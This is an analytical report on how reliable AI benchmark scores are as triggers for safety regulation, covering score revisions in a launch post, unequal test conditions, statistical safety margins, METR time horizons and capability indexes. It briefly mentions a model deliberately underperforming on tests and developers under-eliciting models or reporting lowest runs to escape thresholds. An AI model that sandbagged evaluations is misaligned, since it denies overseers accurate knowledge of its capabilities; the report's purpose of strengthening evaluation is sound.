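Normal variation could account for the FrontierMath changes, so they do not prove manipulation. Tier 4, the hardest part of this mathematics benchmark, has 43 problems, two of them public, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Scores are normally based on the other 41, so each problem is worth 2.4 points, and Fable's fall from 87.8% to 78% is a drop from 36 solved problems to 32. If a model had an 83% chance of solving each problem, two runs would differ by four or more problems about 30% of the time. The real probability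 is lower because a model solves some problems on every run and others on none.

Chance does not explain why OpenAI replaced one result with another and later restored the first. Forlini reports that scores for other companies' models usually come from published leaderboards, so OpenAI may have switched between sources. The FrontierMath row has no footnote that would settle this. OpenAI's Lithuanian version of the post also differs from the English one, giving the older Claude Fable 5 a score of 90.2% instead of 87.8%, a difference of one problem.

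Astra scored 97.6% on this benchmark in every version, but its lead over Fable 5.1 grew from about 10 points to about 20 and then shrank. Sol was almost five points behind Fable in the first version, 2.5 points ahead in the second, level the next day and behind again later. Under a rule that exempted any model scoring no higher than Fable, an official who relied on the post would have exempted Sol at 2:23 p.m., covered it three hours later and exempted it again the next day, although neither model had changed.

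The hallucination rates are harder to attribute to chance. Both models' rates fell by similar amounts, 2.2 and 2.8 points, then returned to exactly their old values. That looks more like a change in the test or its grading, which OpenAI then reversed. Astra's rate was about a fifth of Sol's while the lower figures were published, compared with about a third before and afterwards.

Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy looked for an explanation of this test in the system card, the technical document that OpenAI publishes with a model. They told Forlini that it contained "barely any details about the evaluation" and omitted even the number of test items. Without that number, nobody can calculate how much the rate should vary between runs.

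It is unclear which test the row refers to. The hallucination section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes conversations in which users had flagged factual errors. The launch post describes a test of a model's misleading claims about its own capabilities, and reports that Astra makes them a third as often as Sol. The rates of 4.2% and 12.2% fit the launch post's description, so the "hallucinations" are probably not factual errors in the usual sense.

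Reuel and Hardy also pointed out that a company can quickly re-run a test under different conditions and publish the better number, a practice known as benchmaxxing. The rise in Astra's programming score from 57.7% to 57.9% between versions could reflect this practice or the correction of a small error. OpenAI does disclose, in a note under the tables, that each score is the maximum at any effort setting. Reporting the maximum partly selects for luck, as does reporting a recommender's best pass through the training data.

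Some revisions helped Anthropic. On HealthBench Professional, a test of clinical questions, Claude Fable 5.1's score rose from 56.6% to 58.1% and Claude Opus 5's from 54.5% to 56.4%. TNW judged that the revisions still mostly favoured Astra. That seems right for the comparison with Anthropic's models on the first afternoon, but Sol's new ExploitBench score made Astra's progress look smaller.

OpenAI's internal version of ExploitBench, the cyberattack benchmark, uses 20 recent flaws in the Chrome browser, so the difference between Sol's two reported scores, 5.5% and 11.5%, is little more than one flaw on average. Astra scored 39%, about seven times the lower score and three and a half times the higher one. OpenAI told Forlini that it might go back to 5.5% because the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy. It restored 5.5% in the later version, but added a footnote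 that seems to argue against using that score, calling it an artifact of a 300-turn limit that real customers would not face.

Both accounts may be true, but they support different baselines. A customer deciding whether to upgrade needs Sol's score at a setting that is on sale, while someone assessing danger needs the higher score. The choice of baseline made little difference in this case, because Astra was far ahead either way and OpenAI had already rated it Critical for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, based partly on expert-led tests.

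Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, was not surprised by the revisions. He told Forlini that the model version, settings, harness and grading are typically all still changing in the last days before a launch. He wanted companies to state what had changed in the test whenever they revise a score. OpenAI partly does this in the system card, which has a dated change log. On 22 September it corrected Astra's HealthBench results for a "misconfiguration", but did not explain the fault or list the old values in the log. The launch post, which far more people presumably read, has no change log.

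### Different methods in one table

A table can also mislead when its numbers are accurate and never change. OpenAI's 2024 launch post for GPT-4o reported a score of 88.7% on MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark. In *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, Chan points out that GPT-4o had reasoned step by step, while the models it was compared with had not. Tested the same way as the others, GPT-4o scored 87.2%, which reduces its lead over Claude 3 Opus (86.8%) from 1.9 points to 0.4. Chan doubts that differences below one point mean anything.

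OpenAI had stated in the caption that GPT-4o used step-by-step reasoning, but a reader could not easily tell that its rivals had not. The company also publishes its evaluation code, *simple-evals*, which it says is meant to make its accuracy numbers transparent and which includes a results table with a column for the prompt. A specialist could use such material to find the mismatch, but most people who saw the launch table would have had no reason to look.

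Anthropic had made a related mistake when it launched Claude 3 Opus earlier that year. It compared Opus's scores with those OpenAI had published for the original GPT-4 in March 2023, although OpenAI had since released the stronger GPT-4 Turbo. On HumanEval, a programming test, this gave Opus a lead of 84.9% to 67%. Anthropic added a footnote saying that Microsoft researchers had reported higher scores for GPT-4, perhaps because of better prompts. Chan read the Microsoft team's code and found that the team had used GPT-4 Turbo, with no special prompts. GPT-4 Turbo beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks where both had scores.

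Chan considers Anthropic's choice reasonable and the resulting error small, since Opus still seemed slightly better in use. The case still shows how copied scores can mislead. OpenAI's figures were correct for the model it had tested, but the name "GPT-4" had since come to refer to a different model.

The Astra post has many more footnotes than the launches of 2024, and they reveal several unequal tests:

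| Benchmark | Difference in conditions | OpenAI's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode (programming) | Astra received an extra message asking for clean code that fits the project | The message resembles one in its Codex product, and OpenAI did not optimise it for the test |
| ExploitGym (attacks on software) | Astra and Sol had no six-hour time limit | Both are fast enough that the limit matters little |
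| ExploitGym | The scores for Claude Fable come from Mythos, the same model with fewer safeguards | None given |
| HealthBench Professional | When Anthropic's service refused a question to Fable 5.1, Opus 5 answered instead | None given |

Only the first two could favour OpenAI. Using Mythos raises the score in the Fable column if Fable's safeguards would have blocked some of the tasks, but the score is then not for the version named in the column heading. The HealthBench figure is for a combination of two models. OpenAI ran that test on the Claude models itself and graded the answers with its own GPT-5.4.

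Even with the extra message on FrontierCode, Astra scored 64.5% on the larger version of the test, slightly below Fable 5's 64.9%. OpenAI also published results on which Astra was clearly behind, such as 57.2% against Fable 5.1's 65% on Humanity's Last Exam, which suggests that the company was not determined to win every row. But a regulator could not assume that two numbers in the same row came from the same test.

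### The tested version and the released one

In December 2024 OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 with a score of just over 25% on FrontierMath, where other models scored less than 2%. After OpenAI released o3 the following April, Epoch AI tested the public model and measured about 10%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*.

The announcement was less misleading than it looks from the two scores alone. A news report carried by BusinessGhana quotes Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, as saying at the time that the 25% came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning the model could do a great deal of computing for each answer. OpenAI's December results also included a lower score that matched Epoch AI's. Epoch AI gave several possible reasons for the gap, including a stronger harness at OpenAI, more computation, and a different selection of problems (180 in OpenAI's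 test and 290 in Epoch AI's).

The model had also changed. ARC Prize, which had tested the December version, said that the public o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and products, and that every released setting used less compute than the December version. *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*, in The Decoder, reports that the public model also did significantly worse on ARC Prize's reasoning tests. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had optimised the released o3 for speed and practical use, and acknowledged that its benchmark results might differ as a result. Since the model, the compute, the problems and probably the harness all differed, nobody outside OpenAI can say how much each contributed to the 15-point gap.

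OpenAI's relationship to the benchmark made the dispute worse. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems, owns them, and can see the solutions to all but a set held back for independent testing. In principle, this access gave OpenAI an advantage over its competitors, but it is not evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on the answers. The public model's lower score has ordinary explanations.

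Meta's launch of Llama 4 in April 2025 was more troubling, because the company promoted a public leaderboard result from a different version than the one developers could download. BusinessGhana reports that Meta admitted the two versions were different, while Forlini writes that it denied artificially boosting its scores. Both can be true if Meta acknowledged the difference but denied acting in bad faith.

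Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later said that the company had "fudged" the results. His seniority gives the claim weight, but the word alone does not make clear which results he meant or what Meta had done to them. The claim does not justify dismissing all of Meta's figures, since the company's published GPQA Diamond score for Llama 4 Maverick was within three points of Epoch AI's.

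Customers are right to feel misled when they cannot get the model behind an advertised score. Which version a safety rule should cover depends on what the rule is meant to prevent. A duty to protect the public from misuse should apply to the version the public can use, including any settings an attacker could turn up. If the danger is theft, or harm from a model the company runs internally, the stronger unreleased version matters more. A test of the public o3 in April 2025 would have understated what OpenAI had possessed since December 2024. Developers would therefore have to report on both versions.

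Rules that use a reference model have a similar problem, because the reference can change after its assessment. In the Astra system card, OpenAI warns that its comparison scores for earlier models may reflect later versions and may differ from the scores it published at their launch. OpenAI adds in a footnote to the launch post that GPT-5.6 Sol in ordinary ChatGPT conversations differs slightly from the Sol in the tables. A regulator would need to name an exact version and make sure it remains available for testing. Chan noted in 2024 that outside researchers could no longer run code-davinci-002, an early version of GPT-3.5, to compare it with a new model.

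## How score errors lead to wrong threshold decisions

Even a regulator who has the right version of a model sees only its score, which can differ from the model's ability because of the test setup or because of chance. The two errors behave differently, so it helps to write them separately:

observed score = true performance + setup shift + random error.

True performance is the average score the model would get under strong elicitation on all questions of the kind in the benchmark. This number matters for a rule about dangerous abilities because people who misuse a model will try to get the most out of it. The setup shift is the number of points the tester's harness, prompt and limits add or take away. It is usually negative because a poor setup can hide an ability but can hardly create one, though leaked test questions push it up. Random error is the part of the score that would change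 if the tester drew other questions of the same kind or ran the model again, and it averages to zero.

More questions reduce only the random error. If the model gets one attempt at each question and the grader marks it right or wrong, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n),

where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. A model with a true performance of 82% has a standard error of 2.5 points on a test of 236 questions, and half that on a test four times as long. Repeating the test on the same questions helps less, because it averages out the variation between runs but not the luck of which questions are in the test. Neither method corrects the setup. A harness that costs the model 3 points on 236 questions will cost it about 3 points on 944.

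### A fixed threshold

Suppose a law requires safeguards for any model that scores at least 80% on a benchmark, and a model's true performance is 82%. With a standard error of 2.5 points, the threshold is 0.8 standard errors below the true value. If the random error follows a bell curve, the model has about a 21% chance of scoring below 80% and being exempt from the safeguards.

Now suppose the tester's harness loses 3 points. The scores then centre on 79% instead of 82%, and the model escapes about 66% of the time. A longer test makes this worse:

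| Questions | Standard error | Wrongly cleared, full elicitation | Wrongly cleared, 3 points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 236 | 2.5 | 21% | 66% |
| 944 | 1.25 | 5% | 79% |
| 3,776 | 0.6 | under 0.1% | 95% |

As the random error shrinks, the score gets closer to 79%, which is on the wrong side of the threshold. The regulator could not detect this problem from a confidence interval, which normally reflects only random error. With 3,776 questions, an honest tester could report 79% give or take 1.2 points and be almost certain of the wrong answer.

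### How wide the safety margin must be

A model whose true performance is exactly 80% will score below 80% half the time, however long the test is. To miss such a model only 5% of the time, a regulator has to act at a lower score. On a bell curve, 5% of results fall more than 1.645 standard errors below the average, so safeguards should apply from

80 − 1.645 × 2.5 = 75.9.

This margin of about 4 points covers only random error. If the test setup might also lower scores by up to 3 points, the regulator has to subtract those as well and act on scores of 72.9 or higher. With the cutoff still at 75.9, a full 3-point loss would make the regulator miss a model at the threshold 33% of the time instead of 5%.

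The wider margin has a cost, which shows up in models that are truly below the threshold:

| Safeguards apply from | True 82%, fully elicited: missed | True 82%, 3 points lost: missed | True 75%, fully elicited: false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 21% | 66% | 2% |
| 75.9 | 1% | 11% | 36% |
| 72.9 | under 0.1% | 1% | 80% |

The standard error can be calculated from the number of questions, but no formula gives the number of points to allow for weak elicitation. To estimate that loss, a tester has to try other harnesses and prompts, or look at how much they helped similar models. One open model's score on repairing software faults changed by up to 15 points depending on the harness. Allowing for a loss of that size would lower the action level to 60.9, and the rule would then apply to many models with no dangerous ability.

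A regulator who knew nothing about the setup would be in a similar position. In Donahue's matched pairs, the differences between developers' scores and independent scores had a standard deviation of roughly 11 points. If the errors in a single score were spread that widely, the regulator would need a margin of 18 points to keep the miss rate at 5%. That spread probably overstates the error, but it suggests that improving the tests would be better than widening the margin.

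Users find better prompts and tools once a model is public, so even an evaluation that was thorough at launch may understate what the model can do six months later. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* recommends leaving room for such improvements or treating a result as valid only for a limited time. A model may also deliberately underperform on a test, in which case its score would understate its capability too.

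These errors matter little for a model far from the threshold. A model that scores 50% would still be well below the 80% threshold even if the harness had lowered its score by 15 points and the random error were twice as large. The Frontier Model Forum notes that modest gains in such a model need not lead to a full assessment, whereas small gains close to a threshold may be important. A regulator can therefore accept rough tests for models far below the threshold and reserve careful ones for models near it.

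### Two uncertain scores

In a comparison with a reference model, both scores contain errors. If the errors are independent and each has a standard error of 2.5 points, the standard error of the difference is

√(2.5² + 2.5²) ≈ 3.5 points.

A new model that is truly 5 points stronger than the reference model will score no higher about 8% of the time. If the reference model was tested with a setup that raises scores by 5 points more than the new model's setup, the average difference falls to zero, and the new model will score no higher half the time.

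Testing both models on the same questions cancels part of the random error. If the two scores have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference falls from 3.5 to 2.5 points, and the 8% falls to about 2%. A difference in setup that shifts both scores equally also cancels out, but harnesses rarely affect every model's score equally, as the two harnesses for ARC-AGI-3 showed.

A safety margin is awkward in a rule meant to exempt models similar to the reference. To exempt an equally strong model only 5% of the time, the regulator would have to require a score at least 5.8 points below the reference's. That would exclude the other 95% of equally strong models, even though the exemption is partly meant for them.

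The regulator could state how much extra ability is acceptable. Suppose it doesn't mind a model that is slightly stronger than the reference but wants to catch 95% of those that are 5 points stronger. The new model would then have to score at least 0.8 points below the reference (5 − 5.8 = −0.8), and a truly equal model would pass 41% of the time. Like-for-like testing would help honest developers as well as the regulator. With the correlated scores described above, the new model could score up to 0.9 points above the reference, and a truly equal model would pass 64% of the time, with no increase in the risk of missing a model 5 points stronger.

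The EU's exemption is stricter because a model must pass several tests, scoring no more than negligibly higher than the reference on every benchmark. With three benchmarks and independent errors, a model 5 points stronger on each would wrongly qualify only about once in 2,000 attempts. If the test setup favours the reference by 5 points on all three, the chance rises to one in eight. Adding benchmarks protects against chance errors, but much less against a faulty harness that affects all of them.

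### The best of several runs

A developer can also raise a score by running the test repeatedly and publishing the best result. Suppose repeated runs on the same questions vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The best of five runs will on average be 1.7 points above the model's usual score, and the best of ten will be 2.3 points above it. If two models are equally good, but one developer publishes the best of ten runs and the other publishes its only run, the first developer's model will score higher ten times out of eleven.

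Scores can vary more between variants of a model than between repeated runs, so picking the best variant can raise a reported score more than picking the best run. McCaslin and colleagues cite earlier findings that companies have sometimes tested several variants of a model and fitted them too closely to particular benchmarks. If the scores of ten equally capable variants differed by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best would score 4.6 points above average.

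Picking the best result is sometimes reasonable. If a tester tries five harnesses and the model scores best with the one that lets it keep notes, the tester has learned something about the model's ability, whereas the highest score from five runs of the same harness mostly reflects luck. In practice the two get mixed up, because a harness can come first in a small trial by chance.

The usual solution is to choose the setup on one set of tasks and measure the result on another. METR does this when it estimates how long a task AI models can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes choosing and adjusting the harness on a small development set, then running the model six times on each task in a separate, larger set. METR also checks whether the model cheated or ran out of tokens in any of the runs. The process typically takes at least one or two weeks, which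 is a long time when a launch is near.

Under a safety rule, selective reporting can instead bias scores downward. With the 5% margin, a model at the threshold has a 95% chance of being caught on one test. A developer that ran five independent versions of the test and submitted only the lowest score would get the model cleared 23% of the time. A regulator can prevent this by asking for the results of every run.

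### How the incentives reverse

In a launch table, a developer benefits from a high score for its new model and a low score for the baseline. It benefits from the opposite when it wants to show that the new model is no more capable than a reference model. If the threshold is a fixed score, there is no reference score to inflate, and weak elicitation of the new model is enough to make it appear less capable.

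The audits of search and recommender research found neglected baselines, and their broader lesson is that people put less work into the side of a comparison they would prefer to lose. In recommender research, that was the old method, which researchers left untuned. In a claim that a model is safe, it is the developer's own new model, so that model is more likely to be neglected than the reference model.

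Reported scores can be too low without any dishonesty. An engineer who sees a surprisingly high score on a test of bioweapons knowledge will check whether the questions leaked into the training data. A surprisingly low score is good news, so the engineer may not look as hard for a broken tool or an output limit that cut off the answers.

If developers merely carried their marketing habits over to safety reports, the errors would often be harmless. In advertising, a developer might compare its new model with a competitor's outdated score, which is usually low. In a safety report, a low reference score makes the new model look stronger and leads to more scrutiny. A developer seeking an exemption would do better to find the newest and best-elicited score for its reference model.

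McCaslin and colleagues describe a more worrying practice, in which some companies have reported dangerous-capability results only for models with safeguards already in place. Those results understate how dangerous the models would be if someone got around the safeguards. McCaslin and colleagues also cite Volkswagen's manipulation of emissions tests on its diesel cars, which is in one respect a closer precedent than the academic audits because Volkswagen needed a low reading to pass.

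We cannot use the audits or the matched comparisons of advertised scores to predict how often developers will under-test their models, or how many points lower the models will score as a result.

### Margins in other kinds of measurement

Laboratories that test water, food or scales have long had to make pass-or-fail decisions from uncertain measurements. *LAB 48 Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), from UKAS, the body that accredits British laboratories, explains that laboratories must account for uncertainty, directly or indirectly. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), an international guide, gives the mathematics for deciding whether something meets a specified limit.

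The simplest rule in the guide is to accept anything that measures within the limit. Under this rule, the chance of a wrong decision can be as high as 50% close to the limit. The guide's method for reducing this risk is a "guard band" between the legal limit and the value at which the laboratory accepts the item. One standard for industrial products sets the band at two standard uncertainties, which limits the chance of accepting a faulty item to 2.3%. In the example above, two standard errors are 5 points, so safeguards would apply from a score of 75.

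A guard band can also protect the person under investigation. In the guide's example, police use a radar with an uncertainty of 2% on a road where the limit is 100 km/h. To be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding, they should issue tickets only from about 107 km/h. The guide treats the choice of who gets the benefit of the doubt as a business or policy decision that depends on the consequences of an error. A rule that requires safeguards only when a model has clearly crossed a threshold treats the developer like the driver, while one that requires them unless the model is clearly below the threshold treats the model more like a product that might be faulty.

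A regulator could also follow the guide in rejecting tests that are too uncertain. In one scheme for checking measuring instruments, a test counts only if its expanded uncertainty (two standard uncertainties) is at most a third of the error allowed for the instrument. An equivalent rule for AI would reject results from benchmarks with too few questions, however favourable the score.

The guide's calculations assume that the laboratory has already corrected for all known significant systematic effects, which is difficult to do in AI testing. In an example about a banned growth hormone in animals, a laboratory adds a known amount of the hormone to ten clean samples and checks that its method finds the right concentration. AI testers rarely have a model of known ability to check their methods against. Usually the closest they get is reproducing a published score, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's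 results, but that only shows that two setups agree.

The guide also applies to a single quantity with an essentially unique true value, such as the concentration of mercury in a water sample. A model's performance under strong elicitation is less well defined, because it depends on what counts as strong and improves as people invent new harnesses. A law could partly solve this by specifying the elicitation effort, such as a number of expert days and a token budget. Without such a definition, a developer and a regulator could disagree about a model's true performance even if both could test it on unlimited questions.

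### When a test runs out of hard tasks

METR's work shows how quickly uncertainty can grow as models improve. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for a task that the model is predicted to have a 50% chance of completing. The tasks are mainly in programming, machine learning and computer security, and METR records how long people take on most of them. It then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The time horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50%.

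To locate that point, METR needs some tasks that the model usually completes and some that it usually fails. The best models now complete most of the long tasks in the set, which leaves METR with few tasks for finding where the curve falls.

| Model | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes |
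| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The first row comes from METR (2026), a note by one of the method's main authors, who had no idea whether the true figure was nearer 3.5 or 6.5 hours. The second comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the test set was nearly saturated and that many of the long tasks had estimated human times instead of measured ones. Earlier intervals typically extended about a factor of two in each direction. In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

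A rule might require safeguards for models with a time horizon of 8 hours or more. By the central estimates, Opus 4.6 would need safeguards and Opus 4.5 would not, but 8 hours lies inside both models' intervals. The outcome would therefore depend on the burden of proof. Both models would need safeguards if the regulator required clear evidence that a model was below the threshold, and neither would if it required clear evidence that a model was above it.

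Running the same tasks more times would not help much. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeating a task that a model always fails adds no information, so METR needs more tasks, and long ones are expensive to build and to have people attempt. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical blog post about the original task set, notes that one range of task lengths has only 14 tasks. With so few, one or two extra successes can raise the estimate noticeably. The post suggests that a developer could lengthen its model's time horizon by training it on computer security contests, which were common among those tasks.

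The choice of tasks still seems to matter less than critics might fear. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models with a larger task set and new testing software, and most results fell within the earlier intervals. But this was a weak check because those intervals were wide.

The human times are uncertain too. A reanalysis by ErnestScribbler, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (November 2026), found that including this uncertainty widened the intervals by 14%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies all the horizons by the same factor leaves their growth rate unchanged.

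A rule about the pace of progress might therefore be more robust than a fixed limit in hours over several years, though less so over one year. Most of METR's longer tasks lacked human times, and if METR consistently misjudged their length, the apparent acceleration in 2025 could be wrong. Doublings may also represent unequal gains in capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was thus much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Under a rule that counted doublings, progress in that first stretch would have looked rapid even though the models had not become much more capable.

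METR has since extended its tests, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, such as designing an AI evaluation for METR's researchers to score. Longer tasks allow the tests to measure stronger models, but scores for open-ended work depend on the graders' judgment, which adds another source of error. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

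### The cost of false alarms

A 5% miss rate may look like a statistical convention, but it implies a judgment about costs. Suppose a missed dangerous model costs M and a false alarm costs F. Acting is worthwhile when the probability that the model is above the threshold is greater than

F / (F + M).

If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the regulator should act once the probability that the model is over the threshold reaches 1/20, or 5%. In the earlier example, with no other information about the model, a score of 75.9 means a 5% probability. A regulator who thinks a miss is 99 times as bad should act at 1%, which means a score of 74.2.

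The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers may prefer to assess too many models, because missing a harmful capability has greater consequences than running extra tests. This argument is convincing when flagging a model leads only to more tests, but less so when it delays a useful product for months or forces a small company to pay for security it doesn't need. More burdensome requirements also give developers a stronger incentive to report low scores, which can make those scores less trustworthy.

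False alarms also use up evaluators' time. At an action level of 72.9, four out of five models whose true performance is 75% would trigger safeguards. If there were many such models, the few experts who can test for biological or cyber risks would spend most of their time on models that are actually below the threshold.

This problem is smaller if a low score threshold triggers a second, better test instead of safeguards. Suppose the second test has four times as many questions and fully elicits the model's capabilities, so that safeguards can apply at scores of 77.9 and above with the same 5% miss rate at the threshold. A model with a true performance of 75% would then face unnecessary safeguards less than 1% of the time, down from 80%. A model at 82% would still go without safeguards only about 1% of the time if the first test understated its performance by 3 points. But if the first test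 understated it by 10 points, the model would go without safeguards 64% of the time, because its score would be too low to trigger the second test.

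## Capability indexes and training loss as limits

A rule tied to one benchmark inherits the faults of that benchmark's questions, harness and grader, however carefully a regulator sets the margin. Researchers have proposed two measures that avoid this problem and would apply regardless of how much computation went into training. The first is a capability index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. The second is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first training stage and uses no benchmark questions.

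### One scale from many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. Suppose models A and B were both tested on a mathematics benchmark, and B and C on a programming benchmark. A and C have no test in common, but B's two results show how hard the benchmarks are relative to each other, so the index can place all three models on one scale.

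Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score a model should get on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. Epoch AI estimates all three together, using only the scores. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The expected score follows an S-shaped curve, close to 0% for much weaker models and close to 100% for much stronger ones, and the slope sets how steep the middle of the curve is. WeirdML and ARC-AGI, two benchmarks in the index, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. To get from an expected score of 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more points of ability on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI.

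The units of Epoch AI's capability index are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and estimates every other model's score relative to those two. It reports that 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched. In the data behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Gemini 3 Pro scores 154.0, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4, so it was probably more capable than GPT-5, but its lead could be anywhere from 1.5 to 8.4 points.

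An unlucky run or a poorly built test harness on one benchmark affects an index less because the index also draws on other benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, states its assumption that a single number can capture a model's capabilities. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own field. That is a serious gap for a rule about biological weapons, because a specialised model could be the dangerous one.

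Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes separate indexes for software engineering, mathematics and cybersecurity, which also show how much the choice of benchmarks affects a model's score. In Epoch AI's example, a model scores 160 on the mathematics benchmarks alone and 155 on the full set of benchmarks.

### Errors near the ceiling

Solving the formula for ability gives

C = D + ln(p / (1 − p)) / α,

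where p is the model's score. The logarithm is the log-odds of a correct answer, and it grows faster and faster as p approaches 100%. The table shows what three small changes in score do to the ability estimated from one benchmark.

| Change in score | Change in log-odds | Change in ability, slope 0.21 | Change in ability, slope 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48% to 52% | 0.16 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| 84% to 88% | 0.33 | 1.6 | 4.2 |
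| 96% to 98% | 0.71 | 3.4 | 8.9 |

The last change is half as large in percentage points as the one above it, but it moves the estimate more than twice as far. The strongest models, which matter most for a threshold, have many scores in this range.

Epoch AI's fit partly accounts for this. It assumes that a benchmark's random noise shrinks near 0% and 100%, but more slowly than the curve flattens, so a score of 97% has only about a ninth of the influence of a score of 50%. A model also needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to get an index value. These precautions address random noise, but the error from a faulty setup does not necessarily shrink near 100%. For example, a server that fails 2% of requests turns a score of 98% into 96%, and the fit cannot distinguish this from a weaker model's score.

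Harnesses can cause much larger errors. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 98.6% with another, both at maximum effort. If that benchmark had the same slope as ARC-AGI, the two scores would be 18 index points apart, nearly the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The index itself would move much less because the fit includes dozens of other benchmarks, unless the harness also raised scores on those.

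### Self-reported scores in the index

Epoch AI runs some of the benchmarks itself and takes other results from benchmark creators and independent leaderboards. For a set of older benchmarks, it took scores from developers' model cards and technical reports. It acknowledges that developers may have picked flattering results for those documents, and relies on the other sources, which publish good and bad results alike, to limit the bias. That seems a fair defence for a well-tested model, but it is weaker for one with few results outside its developer's report.

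The fit doesn't correct for differences in method between sources either. Donahue found that developers' scores averaged 5 points higher than independent ones. If a developer reports 95% and an outside tester gets 90%, the difference corresponds to 3.6 index points at a slope of 0.21. Epoch AI also sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimise harder for popular benchmarks, which would make the gap between their models and closed models look smaller than it is.

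Epoch AI publishes its code, so outsiders can investigate this by leaving out every self-reported score, repeating the fit and seeing which models' index scores change. The option of an independent check is useful because Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, funded the original paper and its staff helped write it.

A legal limit would also need a fixed version of the index. Epoch AI repeats the fit as new results arrive, so a model's value can shift slightly even if its own data have not changed. Under a limit of 180, a model at 179.8 could exceed the limit after Epoch AI added results for a different model.

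### Anthropic's internal index

Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's ECI code for internal use. According to *Epoch AI*, online notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the internal version covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Few results connect the two groups, so the internal scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. The names caused confusion at first, and Anthropic (2026) revised the system card a day after publication to distinguish its "internal fork of ECI" from the public leaderboard. Later accounts call the internal version AECI.

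Anthropic used the index to help judge whether Mythos Preview had crossed its threshold for automated AI research. It reasoned that if AI had begun to speed up its research, its models' scores should rise faster than before. *Overview*, a summary of the same system card, reports that the rate of improvement did increase, by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3 depending on where the analyst places the bend in the trend line. Anthropic attributed the bend to advances by human researchers and concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, though with less confidence than for any earlier model.

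A rule triggered by a doubling of the pace would have taken effect at one end of that range but not at the other. If the analyst places the bend later, fewer models remain on the steep side, and the result depends more on the newest one.

Outsiders cannot repeat the calculation without the internal benchmarks, but they can check whether the public index shows the same pattern. According to *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, it does. Anthropic's public scores began to rise about twice as fast in late 2025, much as OpenAI's had in 2024. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. That would explain the faster rise even if AI systems did not speed up the research, but public scores cannot show whether the explanation is correct.

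The internal index is less suitable for comparing companies. In the figures 机器之心 took from Kaplan's December post, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 and GPT-6.2 Astra 176.4. Anthropic ran all the tests, but it tested the Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the publicly available one, so the 3-point lead comes from unequal tests.

### How pretraining loss works

To measure pretraining loss, a tester gives a model a text that it has not trained on and records the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. For a text of N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N,

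loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N.

Perplexity is e raised to this number, so log-perplexity is another name for the loss. Lower values mean better predictions.

If a text has three tokens and model A gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5, its loss is (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.69) / 3 = 0.92. If model B gives each token a probability of 0.5, it predicts the text better and its loss is lower, at 0.69.

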